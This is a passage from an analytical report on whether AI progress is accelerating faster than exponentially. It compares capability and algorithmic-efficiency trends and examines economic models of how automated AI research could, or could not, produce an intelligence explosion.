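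In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of posts, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argued in November 2026 that the frontier did not double its pace in 2024 and again in 2025, which would have been the kind of repeated speedup that super-exponential growth requires. Instead, OpenAI's progress sped up once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. The frontier is the best model from any company, so it followed OpenAI's faster line first and has now switched to Anthropic's. On this view, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

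Epoch AI's public scores mostly agree. OpenAI's best models gained 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and 16.5 a year from then until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, so their pace hardly changed. Anthropic's best models gained 12.9 points a year before October 2025 and 22.4 a year after that, up to Fable 5. That is a 1.7-fold increase, but it depends heavily on Fable 5. If the calculation stops at Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, the increase is only 1.3-fold.

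Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with no change in the underlying rate, but he argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Those scores do strengthen the case that Anthropic's pace has changed, but a year of data since the change is too little to show whether the pace is still changing or has settled at a new constant rate.

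### Rates of algorithmic progress

Capability trends reflect both better methods and more computing power, whereas estimates of algorithmic progress are meant to isolate the effect of better methods. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency has recently grown about threefold a year, doubling every seven or eight months.

Older estimates imply lower rates. Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023 is equivalent to a factor of 2.5 a year, and Gundlach and colleagues' experimental total of 3,360 is equivalent to 2.1 a year. Patel and Han's results for recipes and data together imply about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2025. Comparing these estimates by date can't reliably show a trend because their methods differ. Even the first two totals, which cover the same years, are more than sixfold apart. To detect acceleration, researchers would have to apply one method to successive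 periods, and the uncertainty in the level is currently much larger than any plausible change in the rate.

The NanoGPT speedrun has a fixed target and a dated log. Contestants halved the training time about every four months between May 2024 and October 2025, and then took about seven months per halving until March 2026. Progress slowed even though the stock of tested techniques kept growing. Techniques imported from outside the contest early on explain part of the slowdown, and a program that runs for under two minutes has little left to cut. The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in general, but it is a direct example of ideas accumulating without progress speeding up.

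### Growth in money, computing power and people

Even if capability did accelerate, recombination wouldn't necessarily be the reason. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Researchers often multiply computation by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", the amount of computation that would have given the same result with older methods. If computation grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold and doubles every 3.3 months. If computation then starts growing tenfold a year while efficiency still grows threefold, the doubling time falls to 2.4 months, even though researchers aren't finding better ideas or finding them any faster.

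The revenue that pays for AI development has grown at an increasing rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd attributes this apparently super-exponential growth to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

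When two quantities grow exponentially at different rates, the growth rate of their sum rises over time. Suppose one company has revenue of 100 that grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, then 4.9-fold, 6.4-fold and 8-fold, although neither company's growth rate changes. The combined rate can never exceed tenfold. The growth rate of AI capability can also rise this way if a fast-improving type of model gradually replaces a slower-improving one.

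More people are also working on AI, as the growth in Nguyen and Eger's count of language-processing papers suggests. In Jones's model, faster growth in the number of researchers is enough to make the stock of ideas grow faster. Someone who looked only at the growth in ideas could mistakenly conclude that existing ideas were speeding up the discovery of new ones.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the recent speed-up at Anthropic. METR tentatively attributes most of the speed-up to help from AI. If that is right, AI capability is adding to research capacity, a feedback that could operate even if the number of untried combinations had no effect. Evidence of recombination would need to show that a given amount of labour and computation produces more progress as the stock of methods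 grows. None of the trends above holds labour and computation fixed.

### The slow decades before 2012

Backpropagation, convolutional networks and the LSTM all existed for at least fifteen years before they took over their fields. The long, slow start of neural networks was therefore probably not caused by the shortage of ideas to combine that slows growth early in a recombination model.

Early neural networks lacked computing power and data. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits using 7,291 images, which took three days on a workstation. In 2012, AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million photographs in under a week, using two gaming graphics cards. According to Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022), the computation used in notable training runs doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, so computation began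 growing faster at roughly the time results began improving faster.

Old methods could do far more than researchers in the 1990s were able to get from them. In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues came close to a controlled test of this. They trained plain networks with ordinary backpropagation, without even convolution, but made them large and ran them on graphics cards with many distorted copies of the training images. The error rate on a standard set of handwritten digits fell to 0.35%, the best published result at the time.

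New ideas also mattered. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's network, which now took about 90 seconds to train on a laptop. He then added techniques invented since the original, which cut the number of errors by about 60% with the same few thousand images. AlexNet also used dropout, then a new method, which stops a network from relying too much on any one unit. Researchers in 1990 with modern hardware would probably have made rapid progress, but they would still have had to discover some of these techniques, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

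In Weitzman's model, ideas are scarce before research capacity is. Neural networks followed nearly the reverse order, since they were short of capacity first and sped up when it arrived from outside the field. Graphics cards are arguably a product of recombination themselves, so it is reasonable to count computing power as part of the stock of ideas when considering technology as a whole. Even then, a curve for AI that is flat before 2012 and steep afterwards isn't evidence that machine-learning methods had to reach a critical mass before progress sped up.

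### Forecasts built on super-exponential curves

Forecasters have nevertheless used super-exponential curves to predict when AI will reach particular levels. The best-known example is the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One of its methods extrapolated METR's time horizons to the point where AI could do the work of the best human programmers. Eli Lifland and colleagues gave substantial weight to a case in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

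This corresponds to z = 0.15 in the growth equation, close to the 0.13 that METR's later data implies if read as a smooth trend. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and together they take ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four and a half months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its length today.

In a June 2025 review, the blogger titotal criticised this feature because it makes the forecast depend very little on how capable AI is at the start, which is odd for a method based on measuring that capability. With those settings, a horizon of 15 minutes grows to 10,000 hours in 36 months, and starting from 15 seconds adds only about four months. With a constant doubling time, growth from those two starting points would take 69 and 95 months. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data badly and that its creators had offered little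 justification for its shape.

Lifland and colleagues accepted some of the errors that titotal had found and corrected the model, but they defended its faster-than-exponential curve. Their main argument was conceptual. A person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so going from one year to two should take fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. An AI that matched humans at every task length would have an infinite horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. This is a good reason to expect METR's measure to grow faster than exponentially eventually, but it gives little support for choosing 10% or for thinking that the measure already does so. The argument is also about how skill relates to task length and doesn't involve recombination.

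In December 2025 the group replaced the model with one in which the horizon depends on effective compute, and each doubling of the horizon can require less additional compute than the last. The new forecasts for full automation of coding were about three years later than the original ones. The group still relied on METR's data, which it called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

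AI then advanced faster in 2026 than many forecasters had expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, already somewhat above the long-run exponential trend. Opus 4.6 reached about half that within weeks, and by March she considered her forecast much too low. In November, Mowshowitz judged that AI's contribution to AI research was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

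Growth can exceed a forecast without being faster than exponential if its doubling time is shorter than the forecaster assumed. For example, a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 that doubles every 89 days passes 24 hours in May and reaches about 150 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naively extrapolating METR's findings at Anthropic leads to superintelligence within a year. This calculation assumes that each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner.

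## Whether automated research would remove the limit on research capacity

AI improvements can speed up later ones only if AI does a growing share of the research. In Weitzman's model, ideas eventually become plentiful, and growth then depends on how much research people can fund. AI systems that do research would add to research capacity, and better systems would add more. This could make growth faster than exponential, but only if capacity grows fast enough to make up for improvements becoming harder to find. Current estimates differ on whether it would.

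### The condition for an explosion

Economists who study automated research mostly start from an equation that Jones introduced in 1995 and later used for the growth of ingredients:

dA/dt = A^φ · L^λ

In studies of AI, A usually stands for the efficiency of AI software, or how much work a system can do with a given amount of computing power, rather than the number of ideas. L is the amount of research labour. As before, λ allows for duplicated effort, and φ shows how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement. If φ is lower, the percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

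With φ below 1, a fixed number of human researchers can't sustain exponential growth. Automation changes this because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in proportion to A. In suitable units, the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(φ+λ)

This is the growth equation from the beginning of the report with z = φ + λ − 1, so growth is faster than exponential if φ + λ > 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) derives the same condition and points out that it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

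In the table, λ is 0.75, and efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year.

| Years | φ = 0.5, fixed human workforce | φ = 0.5, AI workforce | φ = 0, fixed human workforce | φ = 0, AI workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 256 | 4 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 9 | infinite | 5 | 16 |

When φ is 0.5, the exponents add up to 1.25. Each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after four years. When φ is 0, the exponents add up to only 0.75. Efficiency in year four is still more than three times what it would be without automation, but each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before.

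Weitzman's model is exactly at the threshold above which growth becomes faster than exponential. Once ideas are plentiful, each new one costs the same (φ = 0), and doubling the research budget doubles the number of new ideas (λ = 1). The budget already grows in proportion to the stock of ideas, so growth is exponential. AI would therefore not make growth faster than exponential just by making research capacity grow in step with the number of ideas.

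But AI could do more than that, because a better method can raise research capacity by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. If every new idea makes AI researchers 1% more efficient and takes the same amount of work to find, research capacity grows exponentially with the number of ideas. Then φ is 1, and growth explodes for any λ above zero. This is the best argument that AI changes the outcome. It doesn't depend on the number of possible combinations, so growth could explode this way even if new ideas didn't come from combining old ones.

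### How short a round of research can get

The equation treats progress as continuous, but AI researchers have to train and test a new system before they can use it to build the next one. Ord calls the time needed for this the generation time. He proves that capability can become infinite by a given date only if it grows without limit and the generation times add up to a finite total. If the generation times are a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total is infinite and there is no singularity, however large each improvement is. If the first is a year and each one after that is half as long as the one before, they add up to two years.

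Ord's result also means that even a fixed improvement in each round can produce an explosion, provided the rounds get shorter quickly enough. In the earlier example of obsolescence by displacement, people can combine only the newest 100 ideas, and one new idea arrives per period. This rules out an explosion if every period takes the same amount of time. If each new idea also speeds up research by 1%, the periods shrink, and infinitely many fit into the time that about 100 originally took. Displacement therefore prevents an explosion only if something stops research from getting faster and faster.

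Even with automated research, something would probably still limit the flow of new ideas. If a tenth of each period is a training run that nobody can shorten, the flow can never exceed ten ideas per original period. If each idea improves capability by 1%, capability ends up growing exponentially again, at close to ten times the original rate. Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He still thinks growth could be faster than exponential for a while, since each round could bring a larger percentage improvement than the last.

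### When several kinds of research speed each other up

An explosion could also come from several feedback loops that are each too weak to cause one alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Better chips, for example, let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

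Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the flow of further software improvements by 0.8%, and the same is true of chips. Neither loop can sustain an explosion on its own, because 0.8 is less than 1. Now suppose a 1% improvement in each also raises the flow of improvements in the other by 0.3%. If both improve by 1%, each flow rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. With more sectors or unequal effects, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects has to be greater than 1 for growth to accelerate.

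In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with 5% of research in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. Although 5% is a modest assumption, full automation of software research is not, so the result is not a forecast of a singularity within six years of today.

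Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, judgment-based odds that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops with better odds are also slower, because building factories takes much longer than changing code. An explosion that runs through chips is therefore more likely than one from software alone, and it would leave more time to see it coming. Trammell and Korinek's review of research on AI and economic growth similarly concludes that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one unless production is also automated.

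### Whether AI software meets the condition

If growth has been steady, two growth rates are enough to check whether φ + λ exceeds 1. The percentage growth rate of A is A^(φ−1) · L^λ. For it to stay constant, λ times the growth rate of L must equal (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Therefore

growth rate of A / growth rate of L = λ/(1 − φ)

If φ is below 1, this ratio is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1. In other words, if software efficiency has been growing faster than research effort, full automation would lead to an explosion.

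Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take research effort and efficiency to have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1, exactly on the borderline. But the estimates of efficiency growth they collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, so with research effort still tripling, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1. Even 0.4 is high compared with the equivalent figure in Kortum's model of productivity in the wider economy, which is below 0.1. AI software has been unusually easy to improve, so the lack of explosive growth in other technologies is not a good reason to rule it out here.

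That calculation assumes full automation. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI already contributes enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubles research effort. With a ratio of 1, doubling research effort doubles efficiency again, so the threshold is about 15% per point.

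The actual gain per point seems to be lower than 15%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model gained 16 points. By the end of that period, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and engineering is only part of research. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

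However, this result is sensitive to the estimate of efficiency growth. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is enough. Efficiency growth since 2024 is especially uncertain because nobody outside the AI companies knows how much computing power recent models took to train.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, argues that adding up AI labour in a single number is misleading, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An intelligence explosion requires both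 to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, while improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks.

How much the remaining human tasks limit research output depends on how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If extra work couldn't make up for any of the shortfall, automating half of the tasks would at most double output, and automating 90% would raise it at most tenfold. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli uses, those limits rise to about sixfold and 370-fold. Research might therefore speed up enormously even if a few tasks can only be done by humans.

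Tadepalli's estimates, like the ratio above, must exceed 1 for an explosion. The estimate for capability, based on METR's time horizons, is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli repeatedly drew the uncertain inputs at random, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth did, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The 49% figure mainly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency grows, so better data could raise or lower it substantially.

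### Experiments, chips and coordination

Tadepalli's model includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but not the computing power they need for experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on experiments and on training data as two things that could slow software progress. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs, and most of the rest on experiments and models it never released.

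A limit on experiments can reverse the result in the first example. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that a 1% rise in AI labour raises research effort by only 0.5%. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.75, the exponents add up to 0.875 instead of 1.25, and growth slows. Growth would explode only if labour accounted for more than two-thirds of the effect. If AI researchers are less able to make up for missing experiments than this example assumes, the limit is tighter. One attempt to measure this, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

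More efficient software also reduces the compute a given experiment needs, which would ease the limit. But small experiments can be misleading, as they would have been for the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better methods help only if training runs also get larger. With a fixed stock of chips, capability would eventually stop growing, no matter how many methods AI researchers invented.

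Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. That can sustain fast exponential progress, but for the rate of progress to keep rising, the stock of chips would have to grow at a rising rate too, or researchers would have to need fewer chips for each improvement.

AI may also be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others. If two parts each use half the computing power, perfecting one can at most double the efficiency of the whole. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck.

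Even with unlimited chips, automated researchers have to divide up the work and combine the results. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers will double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulation of the production line, would let more people work at once.

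Jones's equation leaves this out, because it assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor. Suppose the number of researchers that a project can usefully employ grows only with A^p, where p is less than 1. The condition for a singularity then becomes φ + λp > 1. In the first example, with p at 0.8, the singularity comes after ten years instead of four. With p at two-thirds, growth is exponential, and below that, the growth rate falls over time. Trammell thinks coordination has rarely been the main limit on research, but this may be because the number of human researchers has never grown very quickly. If so, we can't estimate p from past data.

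Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people in some ways, since they can share code and results without years of training. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. This is a particular problem for recombination, because a thousand different researchers would explore far more combinations than a thousand copies that all favour the same ones.

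### Searching a growing number of combinations

The models so far use AI to increase the amount of research. Agrawal and colleagues instead look at how AI could help human researchers choose among combinations, which makes the number of combinations matter again. A researcher who has access to k ideas can form 2^k combinations, and the number of discoveries is proportional to

(2^(θk) − 1)/θ

where θ measures how well people can search. As θ approaches zero, the expression approaches 0.69 · k, and discoveries rise only in proportion to the number of accessible ideas. If θ is 0.01, 100 accessible ideas give 100 discoveries instead of 69, and 1,000 give about 102,000 instead of 693. A slight ability to search makes an enormous difference, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. If θ stays above zero as ideas accumulate, the growth rate eventually rises without limit.

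Agrawal and colleagues assume that automated research doesn't remove the limit on research capacity. In their model, the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any search technology, and θ falls to zero. A new AI tool speeds up discovery for a while, but long-run growth returns to its old exponential rate. They say they find this appealing partly because a growth rate that kept rising would break any reasonable growth model. The return to exponential growth therefore follows from an assumption they chose.

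The assumption also isn't quite strong enough to keep discoveries in proportion to accessible ideas. For that, θ has to fall at least as fast as k rises. If k grows a hundredfold and θ falls only tenfold, the number of discoveries still explodes, even though θ is approaching zero. Whether AI-assisted search leads to an explosion depends on how quickly AI gets worse at picking good combinations as their number grows, and nobody has measured this.

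AI can permanently raise growth in this model by giving researchers access to more of what other people know. The number of accessible ideas is A^φ, where A is now the total stock of ideas and φ is below 1 because nobody can keep up with everything. Long-run growth is λ · n/(1 − φ), where n is the population growth rate. If n is 1% and λ is 1, a tool that raises φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises growth from 2% to 2.5% a year.

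Growth is still exponential, but only because human researchers do the work and their number grows at a constant rate. Once θ has fallen to zero, the equation has the same form as Jones's. If AI supplied research labour in proportion to A, growth would again explode whenever φ + λ exceeded 1, even though limited search can stop combinations from causing an explosion.

### Whether AI makes research more ambitious

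Even with more research capacity, researchers might still avoid the most valuable combinations. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models how companies choose how different the ideas they combine should be. Distant ideas are less likely to work together but lead to bigger improvements when they do, and they create connections that others can build on. AI makes distant combinations more likely to succeed by giving companies access to knowledge outside their own field. But it also helps their competitors, so each innovation earns profits for less time before a better one replaces it, which gives companies less reason to take risks.

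In the simplest version, the best distance to aim for is proportional to AI's power in research, which depends on

α^κ · (1 − α)^(1−κ)

where α is the share of tasks that AI does and κ is between 0 and 1. This is highest when α equals κ. If κ is 0.6, companies that automate 90% of tasks aim 27% less far than those that automate 60%, and at 99% they aim 69% less far. With full automation, the distance is zero. Bazzichi and colleagues conclude that fully AI-driven research would undermine the creation of knowledge.

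That conclusion comes directly from the formula, which makes AI useless for recombination if humans do none of the work. The paper's reasons for this assumption are plausible for today's systems: AI works best in fields that already have a lot of data, and companies that use similar AI tools tend to converge on the same ideas. But future systems might not have these weaknesses. The model also takes AI's productivity as given, so it leaves out the feedback loop that could cause an explosion, in which research improves the AI that does the research.

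The effect of competition is more convincing. Bazzichi and colleagues assume that the price of AI rises in step with knowledge, which keeps growth steady. When they let the price fall instead, more companies enter, innovations replace each other sooner, companies choose closer combinations, and growth is slower. So cheaper research can produce more new ideas but less progress, if most of the ideas are small.

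### What AI has contributed so far

The models can't be used to determine how much research AI can do, and the direct evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI-generated ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with human ones, but a high rating doesn't show that an idea works. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra (2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both execution and taste, meaning the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. Taste matters a great deal for recombination because a researcher without it wastes experiments on combinations that are unlikely to work.

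AI does much better on some tasks than on others. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but have low pass rates on complex debugging problems. These results may not carry over to an AI laboratory, because benchmark questions differ from the problems of training a real language model.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

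Estimates of the overall effect on productivity vary widely. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, compared with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. People are poor judges of this effect, and in a 2025 experiment AI actually slowed down experienced programmers. METR's tentative finding that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is more direct evidence that the feedback loop is operating, but it doesn't show that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

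AI can add much research capacity without inventing new methods. If people supply the ideas and AI writes the code and runs the experiments, each researcher can test many more combinations. Growth could then speed up considerably until the supply of good human ideas or chips became the limit.

AI may also make new combinations easier to think of without making them equally easy to test. That would resemble the later stage of Weitzman's model, when there are more combinations than anyone has the resources to test and additional ones add almost nothing.

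In AI research, an agent can start most experiments itself and read the results as soon as they finish. The amount it can test will therefore depend mainly on how many chips it has and how large an experiment must be to give a reliable result.
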